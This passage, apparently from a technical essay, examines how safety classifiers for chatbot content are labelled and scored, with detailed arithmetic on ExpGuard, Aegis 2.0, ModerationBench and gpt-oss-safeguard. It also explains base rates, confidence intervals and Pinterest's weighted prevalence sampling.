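A bigger problem is the guideline the bankers followed, which was to mark a prompt as unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behaviour or a way around the law, and to mark everything else as safe. Asking for unqualified advice is usually legal, so a banker following the guideline would mark as safe a question about whether to move a pension into a single share, however bad the likely answer. The check could therefore confirm labels for fraud but not for advice.

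In the full dataset, 97% of the harmful financial items are labelled as fraud or criminal planning, and only 36 of 5,161 as unqualified advice. In medicine, advice is the largest harmful category, with 1,094 of 4,022 items. High agreement between bankers and models about financial crime is therefore weak evidence that the models label medical advice as a doctor would, and even weaker evidence that they label it as the owner of a particular policy would.

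### Labels that a policy's owner might reject

Choi and colleagues present some disputable items as good examples of hidden harm. One is a request for the simplest process for arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome of an event with different bookmakers whose odds differ enough to guarantee a profit. They explain the harmful label by saying that this "isn't always illegal" but that many betting platforms forbid it. Breaking a bookmaker's terms of service is not normally a crime, so the prompt would probably be safe under the bankers' guideline. A betting company might well want its chatbot to refuse the question, while a personal finance site might not.

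Another example is a question about how to question potential jurors to exclude those "with diverse viewpoints". Lawyers in the United States may reject a limited number of jurors without giving a reason, though not because of their race or sex. The person asking could be trying to hide illegal discrimination, or could be a lawyer who wants jurors likely to favour a client, which is an ordinary part of the job. The paper also presents the reply as harmful, but many trial lawyers would find nothing wrong with its advice to prepare a list of open-ended questions.

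The medical example is much better. It is a question about how to give a patient an enema using solutions made for intravenous feeding. A layperson may think this is routine nursing, but according to the paper it risks infection and a dangerous imbalance of salts in the body. The pipeline's designers wanted examples like this one, where a reader needs medical knowledge to see the danger.

The models' written reasoning also shows that they applied different definitions of advice. Gemini did not label a reply about a currency trading strategy as unqualified advice because the reply was "describing a strategy, not advising an individual". That is close to a rule against tailored advice. Claude and Qwen labelled the question about Durkan's test as unqualified advice even though it mentions no individual patient, which is closer to a rule against any procedural information. When models apply different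 rules, the labels chosen by majority vote may not follow any rule consistently.

A trading strategy that exploits small delays in currency prices also got opposite labels depending on whether a user asked for it or a chatbot supplied it. When a user asked for such a strategy, Claude and Gemini labelled the question as fraud and outvoted Qwen. When a chatbot supplied one, they outvoted Qwen again by labelling the answer as harmless, and Claude called the strategy a legitimate form of trading. A policy could have a reason to treat questions and answers differently, but it would be strange to prohibit the question and permit a full answer to it.

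Referring the user to a professional doesn't guarantee a safe label either. In one item, a user asks for the fastest way to exploit loopholes and avoid prosecution, and the reply recommends seeing a criminal defence lawyer and following the law. The dataset labels the reply unsafe. The label may come from a category other than advice, but it is hard to see which chatbot policy would prohibit that reply. ExpGuard's categories are partly modelled on the MLCommons standard, whose disclaimer rule would permit such advice.

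### Whether a score near zero means poor detection

OpenAI's Moderation API scored 0.5% on ExpGuard's prompts, most likely because of a missing rule. To check this, the category counts can be used to estimate roughly what a perfect classifier with the API's categories would have scored. Those categories cover sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm.

In finance, only 12 of the 5,161 harmful items in the full dataset fall under any of these headings. If the test set has a similar mix, a classifier that applied OpenAI's categories perfectly would get an F1 of about 0.5%. The API's score of 0.0% therefore results almost entirely from the mismatch between its policy and the test, and is not evidence that the API misinterprets financial terms.

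In medicine, however, a missing category can't explain why OpenAI's API got an F1 of only 1.0%. About 22% of the harmful medical items are labelled as violence or self-harm, so a perfect classifier for those two categories alone would score about 37%. ShieldGemma, which has only four categories but covers content that harms oneself or others, scored 38.5%. Either the API misses violence and self-harm when a prompt describes them in clinical language, as Choi and colleagues suggest, or the three models used these categories more broadly than OpenAI does. OpenAI's policy experts could test this by relabelling about a hundred of the medical items under their own policy.

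The low scores are still useful to a bank choosing a classifier, because they show that nearly all of these prompts would get through if the bank installed only OpenAI's API. But what the bank should do next depends on why the prompts get through. A classifier with no rule against fraud needs a different policy or a second classifier beside it, while one that has the rule but misses the prompts needs better training.

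### Aegis 2.0 and the advice that annotators noticed

A category for advice existed before these datasets. In 2021, researchers who catalogued unsafe chatbot replies included "unauthorized expertise", meant mainly for medical advice from a chatbot with no qualifications. The category in Aegis 2.0 developed from annotators' notes.

Twelve people labelled the conversations in Aegis 2.0, with at least three labels for each, and supervisors regularly re-examined a sample of their work. Agreement between annotators was about 74%, not corrected for chance. That figure covers the whole dataset, which includes plenty of openly violent and sexual material, so agreement on advice could be much lower.

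Ghosh and colleagues let annotators report new kinds of risk because nobody can list them all in advance. This is a good way to find new categories but a poor way to label them consistently. An annotator who thought a reply about doses was harmless would have marked it as safe and never reached the box for other risks. One who disliked the reply might have written "medical advice" or chosen "Needs Caution" instead. The items labelled as unauthorised advice are therefore only those that an annotator noticed and described in those terms, and a conversation without the label may still contain advice. A classifier that correctly flags such a conversation may be marked wrong.

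The general instructions probably added to this problem by encouraging annotators to consider whether a text made them feel uncomfortable. That may help with a veiled threat, but polite advice to take a dangerously wrong dose is unlikely to make annotators uncomfortable unless they know the correct dose.

"Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 conversations that people labelled, or about 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of these as safe in their experiments and left the stricter alternative for later work. This choice can matter a lot for professional subjects, as the two versions of Aegis Guard in the table of F1 scores show. They differ mainly in that the defensive version treats borderline content as unsafe and the permissive one treats it as safe. Their average F1 scores for prompts are almost the same on six general test sets, at 75.5% and 75.1%, but the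 defensive version is 12.4 points ahead on ExpGuard's prompts. Much of what is labelled harmful in ExpGuard would apparently count as borderline in Aegis Guard's training data, so the ranking depends heavily on whether borderline content counts as unsafe, which is for the policy's owner to decide.

Aegis 2.0 also offers direct evidence that scores depend on how well a classifier's categories match those of the test. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of their classifier with twelve core categories and another with nine finer ones added, including advice and malware. Both versions learned from the same items with the same safe or unsafe labels. With the longer list, F1 rose from 81.6% to 83.3% on WildGuard's prompts, which include those subjects, and fell from 78.9% to 75.9% on OpenAI's test set, which follows a policy without them. These differences shrank to a point or less when the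 team added more refusals to the training data, so other factors can easily mask the effect.

### A written rule that points both ways

For a separate experiment on adapting a classifier to new categories, Ghosh and colleagues wrote definitions of medical, legal and financial advice. Each definition lists what a text should not do and what it can do, and gives some examples of violations. This is far more detailed than a category name and close to the form that OpenAI and Zentropi recommend.

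The policy doesn't settle whether an answer that gives the standard adult dose of ibuprofen is a violation. Its medical rule permits general information about medications but prohibits information that people could use to treat themselves without consulting a professional, and a standard dose fits both descriptions. One of the policy's examples of a violation is about ibuprofen, but it tells the reader both to take some for a headache and not to waste money on a doctor. An annotator can't tell whether the violation is recommending the drug or discouraging the visit.

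The legal rule has a similar problem. Most of its examples are things an adviser might say, such as a law student offering to help with someone's court case. But one is a question from an undocumented immigrant about how to avoid deportation. A question isn't advice, so the example only makes sense if the rule is also meant to cover requests for advice, or for help in evading the law. The text mentions evasion but doesn't specify whether asking for advice is a violation, so two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether an ordinary question from a tenant facing eviction breaks the rule.

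Developers of determinate policies try to close such gaps by rewording the policy, but someone first has to ask its author whether it should allow a response that states the standard dose.

### Rules borrowed from the professions

A developer could try to avoid this by taking the rules from professional bodies, which have far more authority on legal or medical practice than an AI company. The American Bar Association and several state bars, for example, have published guidance on generative AI. A developer could break such guidance into short rules and, for each rule, have a language model write a request that violates it, then edit that request slightly to make it harmless. Every item would then have a traceable source, unlike those in ExpGuard.

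Bar associations write their guidance for lawyers, and it is mostly about protecting clients' confidences, checking citations and charging fair fees. To turn it into a list of things a chatbot must refuse, a developer has to look for ways someone could misuse a chatbot, and will end up with requests to forge evidence, coach a witness to lie or invent a precedent. These requests are worth testing, but they are much easier to label than a tenant's question about eviction, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help with perjury.

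A high score on legal items of this kind would therefore be evidence that a classifier detects misconduct, but could easily be mistaken for evidence that it detects advice. The source of the rules also doesn't determine whose intent the labels should reflect. A state bar can say what it regards as practising law without a licence, but only OpenAI can say whether its ban on "tailored advice" is meant to follow the bar's definition.

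### Working out which rule a rater followed

If nobody recorded the rule used to label an existing dataset, it may be possible to infer it from the labels, as Oesterling and colleagues did for individual raters at Apple. Each rule in their method combines concepts in the conversation, such as "user: asks for advice", and the method predicts "unsafe" if a conversation matches any of the rater's rules.

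The researchers first tested this method on labels with a known difference. They told GPT-4o to label one copy of a dataset as if weapons were acceptable and another as if drugs were, and the inferred rules recovered that difference. On new items about drugs and weapons, the rules matched between 71% and 83% of the labels from five ordinary language models, which is good for such simple rules but leaves at least 17% of the labels unexplained.

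The method could show whether a rater labelling dose questions had flagged every mention of a dose or only those adjusted to the user. It has already shown that some raters marked replies as unsafe because the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful subject, while the experts considered those replies safe. A pharmacist would normally ask about kidney disease or other medicines before recommending ibuprofen, so labels from such raters would penalise a chatbot for taking the same care.

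Inferred rules should be read cautiously, though, because they can predict a label without giving a believable reason for it. The rule that predicted an "unsafe" label for the reply suggesting tea for a cough combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a chatbot refusing to comply. None of these is medical advice, and suggesting tea isn't obviously a refusal. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show what raters disagree about but not why.

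The method is also awkward for policies that make exceptions, because it assumes that a text is safe until some concept counts against it, and that no concept can make a text safer. Under the MLCommons standard, a disclaimer does make a text safer. The researchers work around this by defining opposite concepts, which here would mean adding one for "gives advice without suggesting a professional". This works only if somebody already suspects that disclaimers matter to the raters.

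### What to record with each label

A dataset can show that its labels for advice reflect a policy's intent only if it includes the policy's exact text, because a name like "Unqualified Professional Advice" fits all three rules about doses. It also needs the policy's version and date. The same exchange could be labeled differently under OpenAI's earlier ban on the "provision" of advice and under its November wording, and whoever maintains the labels has to know which items a change affects.

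Each item also needs the context the rule depends on, such as the user's age and health and whether a pharmacist sees the reply first. If the dataset's creators invent this context, they can write the same exchange with and without a pharmacist and check that the label changes when it should.

Finally, the people who own the policy have to rule on the borderline cases before seeing a model's label, and explain each ruling in a sentence. Among ExpGuard's medical items kept after the vote, the three models were split on about 45%. At that rate, a test set of 771 items would need roughly 350 rulings, which would take only about 17 hours at three minutes each. The owners should also check a sample of the unanimous items for shared errors. If they can't agree on the case of the standard adult dose, they need to finish writing the rule before anyone can measure how accurately a classifier applies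 it.

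## How policy wording and test samples change the measured score

Even after a policy's owners have settled the borderline cases, the same classifier can get very different scores, because a score also depends on the wording of the policy in the prompt and on where the test items come from. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, varied both. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose moderation service publishes the labels it applies. The posts come in four samples of 1,000:

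- random posts from March to December 2025
- moderated posts, which Bluesky's service had labelled, balanced across nine labels
- near-moderated posts, which closely resemble the moderated ones but had no label
- safe posts from verified organisations such as newsrooms and universities

Two of the researchers separately labelled every post, using Bluesky's public definitions and a codebook they had written for difficult cases. A third researcher settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two was 0.813. None of the labels came from professional moderators.

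### One model, four samples

The table shows results, in per cent, for Gemini 3.5 Flash with the full policy in its prompt. It was the best of the twelve general-purpose models on random posts. The last column is the F1 of a classifier that flags every post.

| Sample | Posts that violate | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7 | 55 | 67 | 60 | 5 |
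| Near-moderated | 34.6 | 80 | 87 | 83 | 51 |
| Moderated | 83.7 | 88 | 97 | 92 | 91 |
| Safe | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Gemini's F1 of 92% on moderated posts is only one point higher than the score for flagging everything. The precision and recall in that row imply that it flagged about two-thirds of the permitted posts in the sample. On random posts, it flagged only about 1% of the permitted ones. Most of the permitted posts in the moderated sample are probably borderline, because Bluesky's service had labelled them and the researchers thought it shouldn't have.

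Much of the gap between 60% and 92% comes from the share of posts that were violations. If Gemini had made errors at the same rates as on random posts, but 83.7% of the posts had been violations, its F1 would have been about 80%. The remaining 12 points come from differences in the posts themselves. An existing system had already found the violations in the moderated sample, so they are probably easier to recognise.

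The contrast is even greater for Shieldstral, a guard model that reads a policy when it classifies content. With Bluesky's policy, it had an F1 of 91% on moderated posts and 13% on random posts, 34% of which it flagged. Part of the reason may be how Majumdar and colleagues used the model. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), it answers one yes-or-no question at a time and by default flags the content if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as flagged if any answer passed that threshold. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of permitted posts, independently of the others, ten questions would wrongly flag about 34%. A higher threshold might have removed many of these errors, so the 13% applies only to this way of using the model.

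Balanced test sets, with equal numbers of violating and permitted items, can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several small open models on balanced samples of about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. The last column below shows F1 recalculated for a sample with 2.7% violations, assuming each model's recall and false positive rate stay the same. All figures are percentages.

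| Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1, balanced | F1, 2.7% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 92.5 | 27.2 | 84 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 73.9 | 15.1 | 78 | 21 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 45.9 | 9.8 | 59 | 18 |

Gemma goes from first place to last. It is still the best of the three at finding violations, but when violations are rare, its false alarms outnumber the violations it finds. Hu chose balanced samples because a test with only harmful items rewards a model for flagging everything. The false positive rate and recall, which the benchmark reports separately, are more useful to a platform than the combined score because the platform can apply them to its own mix of content. The result is still only a rough guide, since Gemini's error rates on Bluesky varied a lot between samples.

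### How much 27 violations can show

In a sample of 1,000 posts, a 2.7% violation rate gives only 27 violations, and recall is calculated from those alone. A recall of 67% on 27 violations has a 95% interval of about 48% to 81%. The published recalls fit 24 violations better than 27 (67% is 16 out of 24, and 58% is 14 out of 24), perhaps because a few posts were dropped before scoring. With 24 violations, the interval is about 47% to 82%.

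That is still enough to support the paper's main comparison. Bluesky's own service had a recall of 12% on random posts (about 3 of 24 violations), with an interval of roughly 4% to 31%, so Gemini almost certainly finds more of what the researchers counted as violations. Bluesky's service raised no false alarms on this sample, and its automatic rules apply a label only at high scores, such as 0.90 for sexual activity, so its low recall may partly reflect a decision to be cautious.

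The sample is much less useful for choosing between good models. Gemini's F1 was 60%, and Gemma 4, an open model, scored 52%. Both seem to have found 16 violations, and Gemini's whole lead comes from about nine fewer false alarms. Another thousand random posts might well narrow or reverse that lead.

These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the reference labels. The two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than the number finally labeled as violations. They settled 21 by discussion, and the third researcher decided the other 10. Assuming each annotator flagged about as many posts as the final labels do, kappa was about 0.41 on random posts, 0.40 on moderated posts and 0.73 on near-moderated posts. The overall kappa of 0.813 is higher than all three because it also includes the safe posts, on which the annotators never disagreed, and because combining samples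 with different shares of violations lowers the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between raters therefore depends on the sample, as a classifier's score does, and a high kappa for a whole benchmark can hide much weaker agreement on the part that matters most.

### More of the policy in the prompt

Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into three parts: the label definitions (242 words), the community guidelines that explain the principles behind them (1,574 words), and detailed rules about what each label covers (1,198 words). The models classified the same posts with the definitions alone, with the definitions plus each of the other parts in turn, and with all three.

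Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to a quarter. This may be because the rules include exceptions that remove many false alarms on random posts, nearly all of which are permitted. For example, the short definition of "rude" covers "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose", which could include someone swearing about a delayed train. The detailed version allows crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group.

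On moderated posts, however, F1 hardly changed with the amount of policy in the prompt. A team that tested only on posts its existing system had caught could conclude that detailed rules add little, and would miss most of their benefit.

Few decisions changed, even on random posts. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict under every version of the prompt on 95% of these posts, and Qwen3.5, another open model, did so on 96%. But the remaining 4% to 5% is 40 to 50 posts, more than all the violations in the sample. When violations are this rare, F1 can be unstable even if a model's verdict changes on only a few posts.

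Bluesky does not publish the rules its moderators follow. The researchers had Claude Sonnet write most of the detailed rules in the prompt from the documentation of Hive, a company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. The annotators used the label definitions and their own codebook instead. A model could therefore apply the rules in its prompt correctly and still be marked wrong where the codebook differed. Using the codebook as the prompt would have tested more directly whether models can follow a written policy.

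Past decisions can take the place of detailed rules. In another set of tests, the prompt contained the label definitions, typical examples of posts that Bluesky had labelled, and some safe posts. For GPT-5.6 Terra, F1 on random posts was almost the same with examples (42%) as with the full written policy (41%), but recall rose from 58% to 88% while precision fell from 31% to 27%. A platform worried about missed threats would much prefer the version with examples, despite the similar F1 scores. Using the past decisions most similar to each post, instead of typical examples, about doubled the average false positive rate, from 13.6% to 28.7%.

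Llama Guard 4 scored worse when the policy in its prompt didn't match the labels. It flagged 15% of the safe posts with its own categories and 4% with Bluesky's policy. Its categories include specialised advice, defamation and elections, which Bluesky's labels don't cover, so some of the posts it flagged from newsrooms and public bodies may have violated its own rules. Its F1 on random posts rose from 14% to 24% with Bluesky's policy, but the general-purpose model it was built from scored 44%, so the mismatch explains only part of its poor result.

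### What this means for advice and misinformation

Bluesky's nine labels cover sexual content, nudity, graphic images, self-harm, intolerance, rudeness and threats, but not professional advice or misinformation. The community guidelines in the prompt mention false information likely to cause immediate harm, but a model could only give it a general label for other unsafe content. A high score on ModerationBench is therefore no evidence that a model can classify either category.

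The arithmetic of samples and intervals applies to any category, though. A chatbot company that tests its advice classifier only on conversations users have reported will probably get an F1 that is too high, for the same reasons that Gemini did on moderated posts. Detailed rules probably help with advice too, since the boundary there often depends on an exception, such as one for doses that are the same for every adult. For misinformation, they help only where they supply the missing facts, for instance in a list of false claims. The annotators disagreed most about rudeness, intolerance and threats, which suggests that small random samples would be at least as hard to label reliably for advice.

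### When every label has to be right

The scoring rule can affect the measured score as much as the sample does. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in two ways, and its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the results below, in per cent. The first column is the share of items for which a model matched the gold set under every policy in the prompt. The other two are F1 scores on a set that OpenAI published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

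| Model | All policies right | 2022 set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal version | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (the base model) | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores of 46.3% and 82.9% are not on the same scale, because the 46.3% counts only cases where the model is right about every policy in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains ten policies and the model is right about each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it is right about all ten is *p*¹⁰, and if that equals 0.463, *p* is about 92.6%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. With five, the same score would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and with twenty, about 96%.

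Errors under different policies are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing item may cause mistakes under several at once. If the exact-match score across ten policies is 46.3%, the average accuracy could be anywhere from 46.3%, if every failed item is wrong under all ten, to 94.6%, if each is wrong under only one.

Exact matching also magnifies differences between models. Under the same assumptions, the base model's 32.5% corresponds to about 89.4% per policy, so a gap of about 3 points on each policy becomes 14 points in the table. This can help developers tell good models apart, but it can also make an ordinary improvement look dramatic.

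Even 92.6% accuracy per policy might not be good if violations are rare in the test set. If each item had an independent 5% chance of violating each of the ten policies, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time on each policy and would get all ten labels right on about 60% of items. OpenAI presumably chose a more demanding test set, but readers can't tell how demanding without knowing the share of items that violated each policy.

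To get the F1 scores, OpenAI used its internal policies for the 2022 set, adjusting one to allow for later changes, and a short prompt written by hand for ToxicChat. The scores therefore depend partly on how well those policies and that prompt match the rules behind the original labels. GPT-5 Thinking scores higher than gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat and lower on the other two tests, so it is hard to say which is generally better at following a policy.

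None of these classification scores is broken down by category, so they don't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard labels professional advice or misinformation. The report's tables for categories such as illicit behaviour and self-harm measure whether the model gives unsafe answers when used as a chatbot, a use OpenAI recommends against.

### A newer test with thousands of rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on exact matching. Its test has 1,000 invented conversations in ten fields, including specialised advice, where one scenario is about how much medicine to give a feverish toddler. Each conversation comes with three policies. The simplest has about 16 rules, and the chatbot has broken five or six of them on average. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third states such rules in invented terms so that a model can't rely on what it already knows.

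The model has to list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke. GPT-5.5 did this for 54.0% of conversations with the simplest policies, 35.3% with policies that had exceptions and 12.9% with policies that used invented terms. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same answers and allowed a small number of mistakes (for six broken rules, one missed and one wrongly added), the score on the simplest policies rose to 89.9%.

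The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% on exact matching for the three types of policy. When it judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant exceptions, its score on the second type rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. It can evidently apply many rules that it fails to combine when it reads the whole policy. A developer could therefore run the classifier separately for each rule, but this would cost much more.

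GPT-5.5 sometimes ignored qualifiers in the rules. One rule prohibited giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data, but GPT-5.5 counted it as a violation when the chatbot said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps". Ignored qualifiers accounted for 58% of the sampled cases in which GPT-5.5 wrongly applied a rule that was related to the topic but had not been broken. If a policy prohibited tailored medical advice, a classifier that ignored the word "tailored" would also flag general information, such as the standard dose of ibuprofen.

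SafePyramid's exact-match scores warrant some caution because the labels came from a majority vote of other language models, and experts checked only a sample. If each rule label independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a perfect classifier would match all 16 labels on only about 85% of conversations. The scores also leave out conversations that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5.

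*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a simpler check for images. It keeps the image the same, changes the policy so that the correct label flips, and measures whether the model's answer flips too. A similar test for advice could take a message that gives a drug's standard adult dose and have the classifier label it first under a rule against all dosing information, then under a rule against tailored advice.

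### Small changes that alter individual decisions

Two versions of a prompt can have the same accuracy and still label the same user's request differently. *Policy-as-Prompt* tested GPT-4o-mini with the same policies written in several styles, using 2,115 requests for playlists at a large music platform, which the platform's moderators had helped to label. Over five runs, a version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90% accuracy and a more concise version 78.97%, a difference well within chance. But the two versions labeled some requests differently, and their accuracy differed between categories.

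The overall scores only loosely limit how many labels could differ between two prompts. If each prompt is wrong on 21% of requests, the two might make identical mistakes or disagree on as many as 42% of requests. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes comparing new content with stored precedents and deciding by a vote among the similar ones. This avoids prompts at the point of decision but makes the result depend on which precedents the system has stored.

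Classifiers trained on labelled examples have a similar problem. Training starts from a random seed, a number that determines some of the model's initial settings and the order of the training examples. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxic-language classifier 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. For roughly 30% of texts, the 35 versions did not all give the same label.

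The 30% figure includes any text on which even one of the 35 versions disagreed with the rest, so retraining once would change fewer decisions than that. Two randomly chosen versions would differ on only about 1.7% of texts if every disputed text were split 34 to 1, and on about 15% if every one were split almost evenly. Unclear cases can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement, because human raters had been unanimous on some of the disputed texts. In one large dataset, the versions disagreed on 38% of statements about race and 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones.

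Gomez and colleagues used small, older models, so their percentages may not apply to current classifiers. Seeds matter much less when a trained model is only answering questions. In tests that Hu repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation of each error rate was at most 1.2 percentage points and usually zero, because the models always chose their most probable answer. This suggests that repeated runs of one model with one prompt will give similar results, but a new prompt or a retrained model can still change the decisions.

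A developer can measure this instability without new labels by comparing verdicts under different wordings of the policy, as in binocular labelling. *Policy-as-Prompt* recommends testing a range of prompt formats and logging every change with the reason for it.

### What a published score needs to state

"Gemini has an F1 of 60% on Bluesky posts" leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to interpret it. A usable version would be longer:

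Gemini 3.5 Flash applied Bluesky's label definitions and guidelines, along with detailed rules based mainly on Hive's documentation, to roughly 1,000 random posts from 2025. It found about 16 of the 24 violations, a recall of 67% (95% interval 47% to 82%), and about 13 of the 29 posts it flagged were false alarms. Two researchers labelled the posts, and a third settled disagreements.

A developer who reports a classifier's score should give the policy text, the sample, the source of the labels, the metric and the uncertainty interval. The developer should also publish the exact prompt, because others can't repeat the test from a summary of the policy. If a single answer from the model covers several policies, the developer should say how many policies it covers and give the accuracy, precision and recall for each.

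Narrowing the confidence interval takes the most work. To measure a recall of 67% to within 5 points either way, a team needs about 340 violations. If 2.7% of posts break the policy, the team would have to label about 12,600 random posts to find that many.

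## Measuring error on live traffic where violations are rare

In ModerationBench's random sample, 2.7% of posts broke the policy, but violations are often much rarer. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Snap estimates that about 0.01% of views on Snapchat go to violating content.

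When violations are rare, a classifier can do very well on a balanced test and still be wrong about most of what it flags. For example, if 0.1% of live items violate the policy, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag about 900 items in every million and wrongly flag about 999, so about 53% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Balanced test, 2,000 items | Live traffic, 1,000,000 items |
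|---|---|---|
| Violating items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violating items flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Permitted items flagged | 1 | 999 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 47.4% |
| F1 | 94.7% | 62.1% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in both columns. But live traffic has 999 permitted items for every violation, so even a low false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. A team that used the share of flagged items as its estimate of prevalence would report 0.19%, nearly double the true 0.1%.

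Most guard models have high false positive rates on public tests. Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4. At those rates, if one item in 1,000 is a violation, only about one in 160 flagged items would be a violation. Its precision on live traffic is probably better, since test sets tend to contain more borderline items.

Small tests can't measure a very low false positive rate. If a classifier flags none of 100 permitted items, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. With a recall of 90%, its precision on live traffic could then be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

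### How Pinterest measures prevalence

Labeling 10,000 random views from live traffic would yield only about ten violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, finds more of them without distorting the result. The company has run the system daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to violating content, so posts with more views count for more.

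1. Every item that someone viewed that day gets a weight, which is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. Items with no score get a typical one, and a small constant keeps every item's chance of selection above zero.
2. The system draws items with probability proportional to their weights. It gives each item a random key, −log(*U*)/*w*, where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 and *w* is the weight, and keeps the items with the smallest keys. This avoids holding tens of millions of items in memory. Typical samples range from 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy.
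3. A language model reads the policy and the item, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The risk score has no influence on the label.
4. The system divides each item's views by its probability of selection, *p*. Estimated prevalence is the total for violating items divided by the total for all items: Σ(*CY*/*p*) / Σ(*C*/*p*), where *C* is the number of views and *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.
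5. The system calculates a 95% confidence interval from how much the reweighted items vary.

The fourth step stops the risk scores from biasing the estimate. In the invented example below, the scores make high-risk content 50 times as likely to be sampled as low-risk content with the same number of views, so each low-risk draw counts 50 times as much as a high-risk one.

| | High-risk content | Low-risk content | Total |
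|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Views of violating content | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Risk score | 0.5 | 0.01 | |
| Draws | 5,000 | 9,900 | 14,900 |
| Violations drawn, on average | 400 | 2 | 402 |
| Views that each draw represents | 2 | 100 | |
| Estimated views of violating content | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Without reweighting, 402 violations in 14,900 draws would give a prevalence estimate of 2.7%, which is 27 times too high. Reweighting corrects the estimate to 0.1%. The interval is about ±0.03 percentage points, compared with ±0.05 for the same number of draws based on views alone.

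Dobi and colleagues got a similar gain in a simulation, where using risk scores narrowed the interval by roughly 46%. On Pinterest, the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy area. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. When the researchers made the simulated scores much less informative, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

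Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise, though. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few unlikely draws carried very large weights. Even in the invented example, two violations among the low-risk draws account for a fifth of the estimate. If the sample contained five such violations instead of two, the estimate would rise to 0.13%.

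### Correcting for the labeller's errors

The confidence interval reflects only the luck of the draw. It leaves out the language model's own mistakes, which can matter more. If the true prevalence is *θ* and the labeller has a recall of *r* and a false positive rate of *f*, then

measured prevalence = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

If the labeller is as good as the classifier in the first table, this gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% = 0.19%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 0.19% but would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate of 0.1%.

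The Rogan–Gladen correction, which two researchers published in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the same equation for *θ*:

*θ* = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%.

This works only if *f* is known very precisely. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 permitted items and find that the labeller wrongly flagged five. The estimate of *f* is 0.1%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from below zero to 0.18%. Recall matters much less, since using 80% instead of 90% changes the answer only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

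Reviewers would need to check about 384,000 random permitted items to measure *f* to within 0.01 percentage points. They can get about the same precision by checking a random 400 of the views that the labeller flagged. The labeller flags 0.19% of views. If 47% of the flagged views are violations, the other 53% are false alarms, so *f* is about 53% of 0.19%, or 0.1%. The labeller has to process some 210,000 random views to produce 400 flags, but machine labels are cheap.

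Pinterest normally tracks the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when *f* exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels is nearly as large as the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the example, *f* is more than half of measured prevalence. A rise in *f* from 0.10% to 0.11% would increase the measured figure by about 5%, and Pinterest's samples are large enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. The team therefore treats a sudden increase as suspect until it has relabelled the same items and experts have checked the ones that contributed most.

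### Why the error rates must come from the same kind of sample

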